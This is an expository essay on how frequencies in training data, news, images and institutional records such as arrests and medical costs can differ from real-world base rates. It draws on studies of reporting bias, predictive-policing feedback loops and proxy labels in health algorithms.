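# Mistaking the statistics of training data for facts about the world

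## What a corpus counts, and three ways it can mislead

Machine-learning systems learn from records such as web pages, captioned photographs, police files, hospital bills and old hiring decisions. They pick up how often things appear in these records and which things appear together. Those frequencies often differ from the ones in the world, because people choose what to write down, institutions choose whom to watch, and past discrimination shaped both the records and the lives they describe. Mistaking frequencies in the records for frequencies in the world is an old error in statistics. It matters more now that many people ask factual questions of language models, which are programs that produce text after training on writing from across the internet.

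A *corpus* is the collection of text, images or other data that a system learns from. A *corpus statistic* is any frequency or association that someone could count in it, such as how often "nurse" appears near "she". The *target quantity* is the frequency or association in the world that somebody wants to know, such as the share of nurses who are women, for a stated population and time. The population and time matter because data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly, as Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, and data from Boston thirty years ago will probably not match Boston today. Social scientists call the target quantity an estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methodological article, urges researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". Otherwise,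 two people can argue about whether a number is biased without ever saying what it is supposed to measure.

Often the target quantity is a *base rate*, the share of a population that has a given property. Checking a corpus statistic against it requires a *reference figure*, a measurement of the target quantity that does not depend on the corpus, such as a census or a random sample. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses the US census this way. It finds that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, while the census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. The images and videos alone could not have shown whether the age gap was real. The comparison is by industry because the census has no figures on age and gender together for single occupations.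 Reference figures also vary in quality, and even a census misses some people.

A language model learns from its corpus in a stage called *pre-training*. Developers collect, clean and filter the text, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, and feed it to a network of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. Many models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. Given "The nurse picked up", the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the connections to raise the probability of the word that does come next in the text. Repeating this over an immense number of examples produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers, using further examples and rewards for outputs that people prefer.

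A base model approximates the probability distribution of the text in its corpus, and an ideal one would match it exactly, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Pre-training therefore rewards agreement with the corpus, which reflects the world only through what people wrote about it. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will invent some falsehoods even if the corpus contains no errors. The problem here is different, because the frequencies in a corpus can misrepresent the world even if every sentence is true and a model reproduces those frequencies perfectly.

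### From the world to the record

The *recording process* determines which events enter a corpus and how they are described. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, by Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, explicitly models part of this process for news writing, assuming that writers leave out whatever readers can infer. A report that Denver beat Kansas City, for example, need not add that Kansas City lost. In records of 55 American football games, extracted by hand from news stories about the 2010 season, 98.2% named exactly one of the winner and the loser. The share would have been 47.9% if writers had omitted facts at random. The difference was much smaller for 56 games that software had extracted from other news articles, where the share was 57.1% and random omission would have given 49.8%, so the strength of the habit varies with the material.

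One formula connects the corpus statistic to the base rate. It is Bayes' theorem, and the upright bar in it means "given that":

P(event | recorded) = P(recorded | event) × P(event) / P(recorded)

The left side is the share of the record made up of one kind of event, which is a corpus statistic. P(event) is the base rate, the share of all events that are of this kind. P(recorded | event) is the chance that an event of this kind is recorded, and P(recorded) is that chance averaged over events of every kind. The corpus statistic equals the base rate only when events of this kind are exactly as likely as the average event to be recorded.

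Some invented numbers show how far apart they can drift. Suppose a rare event makes up 1 in 1,000 of all the things that happen in a town, and people write it up half the time. Everything else is common, and people write up a common event once in 10,000 times. Out of a million events:

| Kind of event | Events | Chance of a write-up | Write-ups | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 500 | 83% |
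| Common | 999,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 17% |

The formula gives 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.0006, or about 0.83. An event that happens one time in a thousand makes up five sixths of the record, even though nobody in the town has lied. A base model fitted to this record would give the event a probability near 0.83.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds of the rare event in the world are 1 to 999. It is 5,000 times as likely as a common event to get a write-up, so its odds in the record are about 5 to 1. Only the ratio of the two recording rates matters. If the townspeople wrote up common events ten times as often and rare ones at the same rate as before, the rare event's share of the record would drop from 83% to about 33%, even though nothing had changed in what happens in the town. A reader who has only the original record cannot tell this town from one where the event really does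 make up 83% of what happens and people write up everything at the same rate.

### Three gaps

In the example, cases are missing from the corpus or overrepresented in it. This is called *selection*: some cases enter the data and others do not, in a way related to the quantity being estimated. *Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often they appear in the data, when that gap is caused by what people choose to write about or depict. It is why "murdered" appears more often than "breathed" in web text. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* repeats a story from Douglas Lenat about Cyc, his project to give a computer common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous. The inference was reasonable given its database, which left out nearly everybody and included only famous people from earlier times.

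A larger corpus does not fix this by itself. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that a person posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to report that 37 people are standing behind a field. Most photographs show something to the left of something else, yet they estimate that in LAION-2B, a web-scale collection of captioned images, only about 0.1% of captions use the spatial expressions they searched for, such as "left of", to describe something visible in the picture.

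A corpus can also mislead when every case is present but carries the wrong label. Data sets seldom record the thing of interest itself. They record a *proxy label*, a quantity that stands in for it, as arrest does for offending and cost for illness. One of Suresh and Guttag's examples is pain, for which a data set may record only the painkillers a doctor prescribed. Imagine (the numbers are again invented) two groups of 1,000 patients, each with 300 people in severe pain. Doctors prescribe a strong painkiller to 80% of the sufferers in the first group and 50% in the second, and to no one else. The data set will then contain 240 prescriptions for the first group and 150 for the second. No patient is missing and every prescription is recorded accurately, but if the prescriptions are used to measure pain, severe pain will appear 60% more common in the first group when it is equally common in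 both.

Missing cases and wrong labels need different fixes, as Suresh and Guttag show with a hypothetical example. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles too often, so she collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He copies her approach and collects many more records of women, but the program doesn't improve. Its labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, used as a proxy for actual qualification, and the new records are labeled the same way.

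The remaining gap is the hardest to see, because the record is complete and correctly labelled, but discrimination helped to produce the state of affairs it describes. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) reports that 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men in 1960. That figure is accurate about who practised law and medicine that year, but it would have been badly misleading as a measure of who was able to practise, or as a forecast. By 2010 the share was 62%. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job she could get was as a legal secretary, so an accurate count of lawyers would have left her out.

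To draw a conclusion about talent from the falling percentage, Hsieh and colleagues assume that the distribution of innate talent among women and black men, relative to white men, stayed constant over the fifty years. They do not test this assumption, but it is hard to reject, because the alternative is that inborn ability shifted greatly between groups within two generations. Their model includes discrimination by employers, barriers to acquiring skills, such as worse schools and closed colleges, and differences in preferences or social norms. In their main estimate, falling barriers to acquiring skills account for 36% of the growth in US output per person between 1960 and 2010, and declining discrimination in the labour market for 8%. Changing occupational preferences explain little. Those shares depend on the model's structure. In a version where people choose occupations purely by taste,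 falling barriers of both kinds account for about a fifth of growth. Both estimates required half a century of later data and an economic model, because nobody could tell from the 94% alone how much of it injustice produced.

### Statistical bias and societal bias

People use the word "bias" for all of this, which causes confusion. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) specifies in a footnote that it uses "bias" to mean discriminatory behaviour in society, not the statistical notion. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, separate the meanings most clearly by distinguishing three worlds: the world according to the data, the world as it is, and the world as it should and could be. *Statistical bias* is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, and it covers both missing cases and wrong labels. (Statisticians usually reserve the term for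 estimators, the procedures that turn data into a number; Mitchell and colleagues deliberately broaden it.) *Societal bias* is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be. It consists of objectionable social structures and past injustice that accurate data record. In their example, a lender has complete and correct figures on applicants' incomes, so the figures have no statistical bias. If women systematically received lower wages, the figures do have societal bias, and lending decisions based on them may carry the difference forward.

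Societal bias can cause statistical bias. If it leads police to watch some neighbourhoods too closely, arrest data become a statistically biased measure of crime. Correcting the statistical bias would not remove the societal bias. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect count of crimes would reflect unequal social structures, including in which acts the law defines as crimes.

The separation matters because a reference figure could settle a *descriptive question*, which is about how things are, but could not alone settle a *normative question*, which is about how things should be. In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. That figure answers the descriptive question of what share were women, but whether an image search for "CEO" should return women 5% of the time is a normative question. Suresh and Guttag, who pose it, would leave it to the people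 affected and other stakeholders, and they mention that Google had already changed its results to show more women.

Some of the disagreement about societal bias is entirely normative. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias, its name for much the same thing, as the dependence of some relevant variable on a sensitive characteristic when in principle there should be no such dependence. Applying this definition requires a judgment about what should be the case. Someone who holds that in data about people "what you see is what you get" will find a legitimate source of inequality in the same disparity. Counting again can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already accept the count.

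But some questions about societal bias are factual. One is how many women could run a large company well if they had the same schooling and chances as men. That question is difficult, and knowing that 5% of chief executives were women doesn't answer it. Someone who reads the 5% as a measure of women's ability makes a factual error, even though the number is accurate. It would be equally wrong to "correct" the 5% when asked what share of the chief executives were women.

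This makes *debiasing* hard to judge from the outside. The term means any deliberate change to data, model or output meant to remove an unwanted association. An engineer who adjusts an image generator until the women it shows at work look as old as the men has brought its pictures closer to the census. If she also makes half of its Fortune 500 chief executives for 2018 women, she has moved the pictures further from the actual count. She may have a good reason, but as a description of 2018 the result is an *overcorrection*, debiasing that leaves an answer further from the target quantity than before. The two adjustments look alike in the code, and someone who objects to stereotypes might welcome both. So when does changing a learned association make a conclusion more accurate, and when does it make it less accurate?

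## How published text and images misstate frequencies

Whether a correction helps depends on which way the record was wrong. Many of the errors in published text and photographs come from ordinary habits of communication. One habit is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the *maxim of quantity* in 1975. The football reporters who named only the winner or only the loser were following it. Writers also choose subjects that will interest readers, and these can include very rare things.

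Whether people over-report something depends on more than its rarity. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone mentions the scratch, because it's trivial. People also report unsurprising things when they care about them. A story about a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed but won't mention the chipmunks. Genre also matters. Sports pages over-report games relative to crimes, and other publications have other biases, so no single correction factor will work for all text.

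### Murders, breaths and crashes

Gordon and Van Durme measured the distortion by counting phrases in a table that Google compiled from about a trillion words of web text, dating from around 2006. "Murdered" appears nearly four times as often as "breathed" (2,843,529 times against 725,034). "Was late" is about 15 times as frequent as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" outnumber phrases such as "my spleen" by about 390 to one, though nearly everybody has both. "Won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", even though most races have more losers than winners.

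They also used Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims, such as that a person may have eyes. It produced 41,215 extractions for breathing and 16,890 for murder, reversing the order in the other count. Part of the reason is that Knext discards a claim about murder unless the sentence includes a victim. Knext also processed different texts, including novels and newswire. The counts therefore depend on the software that extracts and filters the text as well as on the text itself, and neither count is useful for estimating how often people breathe.

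Crashes allow a better comparison, because the US Department of Transportation counts them. The last column here divides the number of phrases by the number of crashes:

| Type | US crashes in 2006 | Phrases in web text, such as "car crash" | Phrases per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

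Per mile, a motorcycle is about 650 times as likely to crash as an airplane, but people write about plane crashes more than twice as often. The last column is a rough guide, because the web text also covers other years, other countries and fiction. Even so, the gap in that column between a plane crash and a car crash is about 18,000-fold. In the invented town, an event got one write-up at most, whereas thousands of people can write about the same real crash.

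Counting sentences can sometimes show which of two contradictory claims is true, because most people who write about the subject are trying to state the right one. Knext, for example, extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse. Counting sentences about murder and breathing doesn't show which is more common, because those sentences don't contradict each other. All of them could be true, and their number depends on how often people had a reason to write them.

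Even in the astronomy case, the share of extractions that contain a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. The Sun goes round the Earth in 28% of those extractions, and such errors can arise when software misses a "not" or processes a fantasy. Gordon and Van Durme also describe an earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims, in which judges found claims that appeared only once less acceptable than those that appeared two or more times, but further repetition made little difference.

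For some purposes, the frequency in text is the right one to measure. For example, a program that parses English needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in text, regardless of how often real cats meow.

Text also contains indirect evidence of what is normal, which simple counting misses. The sentence "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and a remark that a glass fell but didn't break implies that falling glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme suggest collecting such sentences because they imply background knowledge that writers don't bother to state. This method is better for learning what is typical than how often it happens, and it is still skewed by what people choose to mention, since they refer to a "plane that crashed" far more often than to a "plane that landed".

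### What people die of and what they read about

News organisations choose stories partly for their novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. The most recent comparison of news with death records, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), covers the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website in 2023. It includes 15 causes that made up 76% of US deaths that year. Among those causes, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the US that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

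Political slant doesn't explain this, because the three outlets divided their attention in much the same way. Acisu (2025), in the method document for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, reran the searches on more than 200 US news sources and got similar shares.

But the most dramatic ratios are too high. The search terms for homicide include "assault", "shooting" and "killing", so they catch articles about violence in which nobody died. The terms for terrorism catch articles about conflicts abroad, but the comparison includes only deaths inside the United States. The coverage and the deaths therefore belong to different populations. Clearly stating the target quantity prevents this kind of mismatch. Acisu also compared the coverage with global deaths, using 2021 figures, and the two still didn't match.

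The neglect of heart disease is harder to explain away. The underlying counts in Our World in Data's *Media Deaths Analysis* include 436 New York Times articles about heart disease in 2023, against 680,981 deaths, and 1,489 articles about accidents, against 181,146 deaths. That is one article for about every 1,560 deaths from heart disease and one for about every 120 accidental deaths. Some of the accident articles are about accidents that everyone survived, but more than nine in ten would have to be to close the gap.

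News coverage misstates trends in deaths as well as their levels. If the distortion were constant, twice as many articles about homicide would still mean twice as many murders. But Isch's *Death in the news*, which examined coverage of 14 risks by several major US publishers from 1999 to 2020, found that changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. People do seem to get trends wrong. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said that crime had risen over the past year, though crime rates fell a lot over the period.

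Researchers can seldom measure directly how likely an event is to be reported, because they need a list of events that doesn't come from the reports themselves. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* uses such a list of 155 suicides in India and estimates from interviews that newspapers covered 39% of them. The estimates range from 29% in Tamil Nadu to 47% in Uttar Pradesh, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

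Published text can also get the overall frequency of an event about right but misstate how often each kind occurs. *News Coverage of Older Drivers’ Fatal Car Crashes* found that two major Japanese newspapers did not over-report fatal crashes caused by older drivers, compared with those caused by younger ones. But the papers under-reported crashes in which an older driver hit an object or crashed alone, which kill the driver or passengers. They were more likely to cover an older driver's crash if it killed a child. A reader could get the number of crashes about right but overestimate how often older drivers kill other people.

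### Unstated majorities

The maxim of quantity also affects how people describe each other. In Flickr8k, a collection of captioned photographs, one caption mentions "a little girl in a pink dress" and another "an Asian girl in a pink dress". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, infer that whoever wrote the first caption took for granted that a little girl is white. They draw on the linguist Stephen Levinson, who argued that listeners take a plain description to refer to the typical case, so speakers add a label mainly when the case is atypical.

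Writers rarely say that a person is white or that a doctor is a man, so a count of labels can miss the majority almost entirely. Comparing counts of "female CEO" and "male CEO" would give far too high an estimate of the share of women among chief executives, because writers usually call a man in that job just "the CEO".

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez looked for this pattern in 20 billion words of English-language online news, mostly from American sources. "Black" came before "woman" about 1.6% of the time and "white" about 0.5% of the time, although white Americans outnumber black Americans by roughly five to one. If the women in these stories matched the US population, writers named a black woman's race about 17 times as often as a white woman's. The match surely wasn't exact, so this figure is only an illustration. "Asian" came before "woman" nearly three times as often as before "man",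 which population figures can't explain either.

Across all the racial labels, the order from most to least mentioned was fairly close to the order of group sizes in the US census, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ordinary correlation, which also takes the amounts into account, was only 0.21 and could easily have been due to chance. The counts are therefore a rough guide to which groups are larger, with the large exception of the majority, but a very poor guide to how much larger they are.

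This causes trouble for tests of bias. A common kind of test fills a blank in a sentence with the names of different groups and checks whether a model's answer changes. Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, trained several language models to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They then filled templates such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage" with the names of ethnic groups. For each group, they measured how often a model wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, and subtracted the average across groups.

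Most of the models had a significantly higher error rate than average on sentences that mentioned white people. They also mislabelled these sentences as positive less often. Kohankhaki and colleagues think a fault in the test explains this apparent prejudice against white people. Writers seldom use "white" when they describe someone, so a sentence that includes the word is unusual, and the models may handle it badly for that reason alone.

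They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment doesn't rule out others. Writers who mention that someone is white often have a reason, such as a story about racism, so sentences that use the word may be more negative than sentences about white people in general. Reporting bias would still be the cause, but it would act through the meaning of the surrounding text rather than its unfamiliarity. Tests of two older models, GPT-3 and Gopher, fit either explanation. The models' text about people explicitly described as white tended to be more negative than their text about other groups, while their text about people of unspecified ethnicity was typically much more positive. A better test would identify who a text is about without relying on explicit mentions of race, for example by using metadata, as Kohankhaki and colleagues recommend.

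Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez built MARB, a data set that uses unlabelled sentences as a baseline. It contains 28,500 sentences from the web that include "a person", "a woman" or "a man". A researcher inserts a label, such as "Asian" or "white", and measures how much less predictable the sentence becomes for a model. In all six models they tested, every label made the sentences less predictable. That result alone means little, because adding a word lengthens the sentence, which affects the measure. The differences between groups are more informative. Labels for race and for sexual or gender identity generally reduced predictability less in sentences about women than in sentences about men, and the difference was especially large for "Asian". This matches the pattern in the news text, but how far language models in general copy or correct such frequencies is a separate question.

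### Young women and older men

Stereotypes are often hard to check because people disagree about how to measure the trait. Guilbeault and colleagues chose age because it avoids this problem. They took 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words. These included occupations, such as physicist, and general roles, such as neighbour. For each category they collected the top 100 Google images, then ran further searches with "female" or "male" added. The searches produced 657,035 images with faces. They hired 6,392 people to judge the gender of each face and place it in one of seven age brackets, with three people judging every face.

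Judges rated women younger than men by 0.37 of an age bracket in searches that didn't specify a gender and by 0.29 in searches that did. In images from Wikipedia, the difference was 0.71. The brackets range from 6 to 20 years wide, so these figures don't convert directly into years. Make-up or a photo filter could also lead judges to underestimate age, but their estimates showed no gender bias in a separate check on faces of known age.

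The ages of celebrities in photographs don't have to be guessed, because their birth dates are public and the pictures are dated. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on the film database IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. These gaps may be accurate for celebrities and still be wrong for workers. If film studios prefer young actresses and keep casting older men, IMDb shows the real ages of the people the industry makes famous. The error comes when a person or program treats those people as a sample of women and men in general. Guilbeault and colleagues think the celebrity gap probably reflects conditions in entertainment, including biased hiring.

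The comparison with the census is therefore the most important part of the study, but also the coarsest. The researchers had no census figures on age and gender together for single occupations, so they matched 867 of their categories to census occupations and compared median ages across five broad industries, using figures from 2019 to 2023. Men looked older than women in the Google images for all five industries, but in the census women were older than men in every year in sales, services, and production and transportation. In management, the age gap was larger in the images than in any year of the census figures.

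At this level, the correlation between the age gaps in the images and those in the census was 0.13, so the gaps in the images are only a weak guide to the real ones. Data on five industries are enough to show that the images are skewed in the wrong direction overall, but not whether images of a particular occupation, such as surgeons, are wrong. Female surgeons might really be younger than male surgeons, even in an industry where women are older on average. According to the abstract, the gap is starkest for occupations with higher status and pay, but those correlations are weak, at about 0.1.

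The same pattern appears in text, which Guilbeault and colleagues studied by examining nine language models trained on it. In GPT-2 Large, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, categories with stronger associations with men also had stronger associations with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. In census data, jobs with more women don't have younger workers. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between the share of women and the median age was -0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. So although a word like "chairman" might be associated with both men and old age because most chairmen are old men, real differences between occupations don't seem to explain the overall correlation. The comparison isn't exact, since the 3,495 categories also include roles such as aunt, but it's hard to see how that could account for so large a difference.

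To test whether such images change what people believe, the researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of 500 Americans in November 2023, of whom 459 finished the task. Each participant worked through 22 occupations. One group searched Google for a picture of someone in the occupation, uploaded it and then estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating ages.

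Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in an occupation to be 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. Compared with the control group, participants who uploaded a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. The pictures can't account for the whole 5.46-year gap, because participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who already thinks of dancers as young women may well pick a picture of a young woman. In the control group, people who thought women were most likely to hold a job already guessed an average age 2.15 years lower than people who thought men were. Searching for images widened that gap by 0.84 years. The 0.84 years is the better estimate of what the search added, though it still comes from comparing a belief about a job with a picture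 of one person.

In the last experiment, in 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names. They matched the names in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, so old-fashioned names could not explain a difference in age. The résumés for women described people who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than those for men.

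The researchers then asked the same model to score résumés from 1 to 100. It gave higher scores to older applicants, but each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or one point over 25 years. This difference is small but could still matter to an employer who ranks thousands of applicants. Older men received the highest scores, while young women scored higher than young men. Its résumés resemble the images and text online, though this doesn't prove that the model learned the pattern there. AI companies keep their training methods secret, and Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* notes that this makes it nearly impossible to trace where a model picked up a particular bias.

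## How institutional records misstate what they record

Arrest files and hospital bills depend on what police and doctors do, although they seem more trustworthy than news stories because officials fill them in routinely and not to interest a reader. An arrest requires an officer in the right place, and a diagnosis requires a doctor who orders a test. What happens to people afterwards also depends on how the institution treated them. A system trained on these records learns about the behavior of police and doctors as well as about crime and illness, and the data seldom make it possible to separate the two.

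### Drug arrests in Oakland

Police records are hard to check because a single city usually has no independent measure of crime to compare them with. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) chose drug use because Americans report it in a large government health survey. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many people in each small square of the map used illegal drugs. They then compared these estimates with police records of drug crime in 2010.

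The estimated rate of drug use was roughly the same across Oakland, but the drug arrests in police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas where most residents were poor and not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac next fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of software that predicts where crime will happen. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, they noted which squares it would have flagged for extra patrols. Black residents would have been subject to these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use hardly differed by race.

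The map of drug use can be criticised for placing people's drug use where they live. Lum answers this in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation. She cites research that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties, and notes that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. A survey of users is a poor guide to the other incidents, such as dealing. But a difference of 200 to one is so large that the map could be quite inaccurate without changing the conclusion about possession.

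The study also used no actual PredPol predictions, as the news organisation The Markup (2021) points out. Critics also told Lum that PredPol didn't predict drug crime at all. The experiment shows what this kind of algorithm does with this kind of record, but not what any police department did with the software.

The police records were correct that officers found far more drug crime in those two areas, and a forecast of where they would find it next might have been accurate. But it would be a mistake to use the records to infer where people used drugs.

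### Records that lead to more records

A forecast can also change the data that the next forecast uses. In another simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime in every flagged square, and added those crimes to the records. The gap in predicted crime between flagged squares and the rest then kept growing. The simulation doesn't show how much more crime extra patrols find in practice.

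*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes mathematically what happens when crime records determine where police are sent and the crimes they find there are added to the records. The simplest case has one officer and two areas, A and B, with the same amount of crime. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the officer has a 50% chance of finding a crime on any day in either area, and that the old files contain 60 crimes from A and 40 from B. Each morning, a program picks an area at random in proportion to the files, so the officer goes to A 60% of the time. Over 100 days, the officer will on average spend 60 days in A and find 30 crimes, and spend 40 days in B and find 20. The files will then contain 90 crimes from A and 60 from B. A's share is still 60%, so the new data seem to confirm that A has more crime, although the two areas have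 the same amount.

In any single run, luck in the early days pushes the share up or down. Ensign and colleagues prove that the program's long-run estimate is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting files and not on the true crime rates.

The long-run outcome is worse if the crime rates differ slightly. In one of the paper's examples, a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, so B should get about 52% of the patrols. But each visit to B adds slightly more to the files, which leads to more visits to B, and the program eventually sends every patrol there with probability 1.

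The average growth rates in this model imply that, with 100 old records from each area and one patrol a day, B's share would take about 370 years to reach even 60%. The loop runs much faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol, which trains on a limited window of recent data. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents, and gave each old record a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the program came to send all patrols to one area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

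The feedback runs away only if a program sends police where the records are and the records come mainly from those patrols. Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, because residents can call from an area that no officer visits. If residents' reports have the same weight as officers' discoveries, and residents report crime at its true rate, the equation in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* gives area A 46.4% of the patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, close to the correct share of 47.6%. The error is larger when the rates are further apart. When the Oakland area with the most incidents is paired with a randomly chosen one, the equation gives the high-incident area about 66% of patrols instead of 61%.

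Residents underreport crime in some places. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police. They also describe a simulation by Chapman and colleagues that scattered invented crimes at random. Hot spots still formed within 48 days, but not when the simulation stopped feeding patrol results back into the data.

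Semsar and colleagues' own study of Baltimore complicates the usual account. It compares PredPol's method with *hot spots policing*, an older practice that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. The simulation replayed recorded crimes over 300 days from January 2019 and gave each officer a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood. Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven of eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap in police numbers between black and white neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that the bias of PredPol's method grew faster, but by the same measure a hot-spot method's bias grew fastest in most scenarios. In some cases the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods.

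The direction of a feedback loop therefore depends on the records it starts from and needs to be checked in each case. The simulation treats the police department's list of crimes as complete, so it can measure how feedback distorts that list further, but not how far the list was from actual crime to begin with.

Evidence from real patrols is thinner. The Markup reports that PredPol's founders ran a trial in Los Angeles and found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have relied on the same skewed records, so it doesn't show that either was accurate. Semsar and colleagues also note that the trial didn't examine where police would be concentrated after long use of the software. The mathematics of runaway loops is sound, but how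 strongly they operated in any particular city is much less certain.

### Cost in place of illness

Police records miss crimes that no officer sees. Hospital bills can be complete, but they are only a proxy for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as closer attention from nurses. Algorithms of this kind affect millions of people. The health systems want to find the sickest patients, but the risk score the algorithm gives each patient predicts how much that patient's care will cost.

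The researchers compared black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which patients qualified for the programme automatically, black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). Their tests also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. The gap arose because the algorithm treated lower spending as better health. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they had less access to care.

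If the algorithm had selected equally ill patients regardless of race, black patients would have made up 46.5% of those receiving extra help, instead of 17.7%. The researchers also trained two models on the same data, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the first model and 26.7% in the second.

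Predicting the number of chronic conditions instead of cost almost doubled the black share of the group, though the other calculation raised it further. One likely reason for the smaller increase is that the number of recorded conditions is also a proxy for illness. A condition enters the file only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people with less access to care have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The count tracks illness more closely than cost does, but it can still make people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are.

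The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for black and white patients. The error came from interpreting a real pattern in spending as a fact about health. Such errors can go unnoticed because the usual test compares a model's predictions with the label, in this case cost, and a model that predicts cost well will pass. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than other biases algorithms are known for.

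Diagnoses have the same problem as bills, though they seem closer to a patient's actual health. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used data on 177,825 visits to look for predictors of a later stroke. They found some sensible ones, such as an earlier stroke, but also odd ones, including sinusitis and a colonoscopy. A colonoscopy is unlikely to cause a stroke. A better explanation is that people who get one, or who see a doctor about their sinuses, use a lot of health care.

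The model was predicting recorded strokes. For a stroke to enter the data, a person must have one, go to a hospital and receive the right diagnosis:

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(goes to hospital | stroke) × P(diagnosis | stroke and hospital)

Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, and 100 people in each group have a stroke. In the first group, 90% of those people go to hospital and doctors diagnose 90% of them, which produces 81 records. In the second, 60% go and doctors diagnose 70% of them, which produces 42. In a model trained on these records, any trait that distinguishes the first group from the second, such as past colonoscopies, will appear to nearly double the risk of stroke. A hospital that relies on the model will direct more medical attention to people who already get plenty of it.

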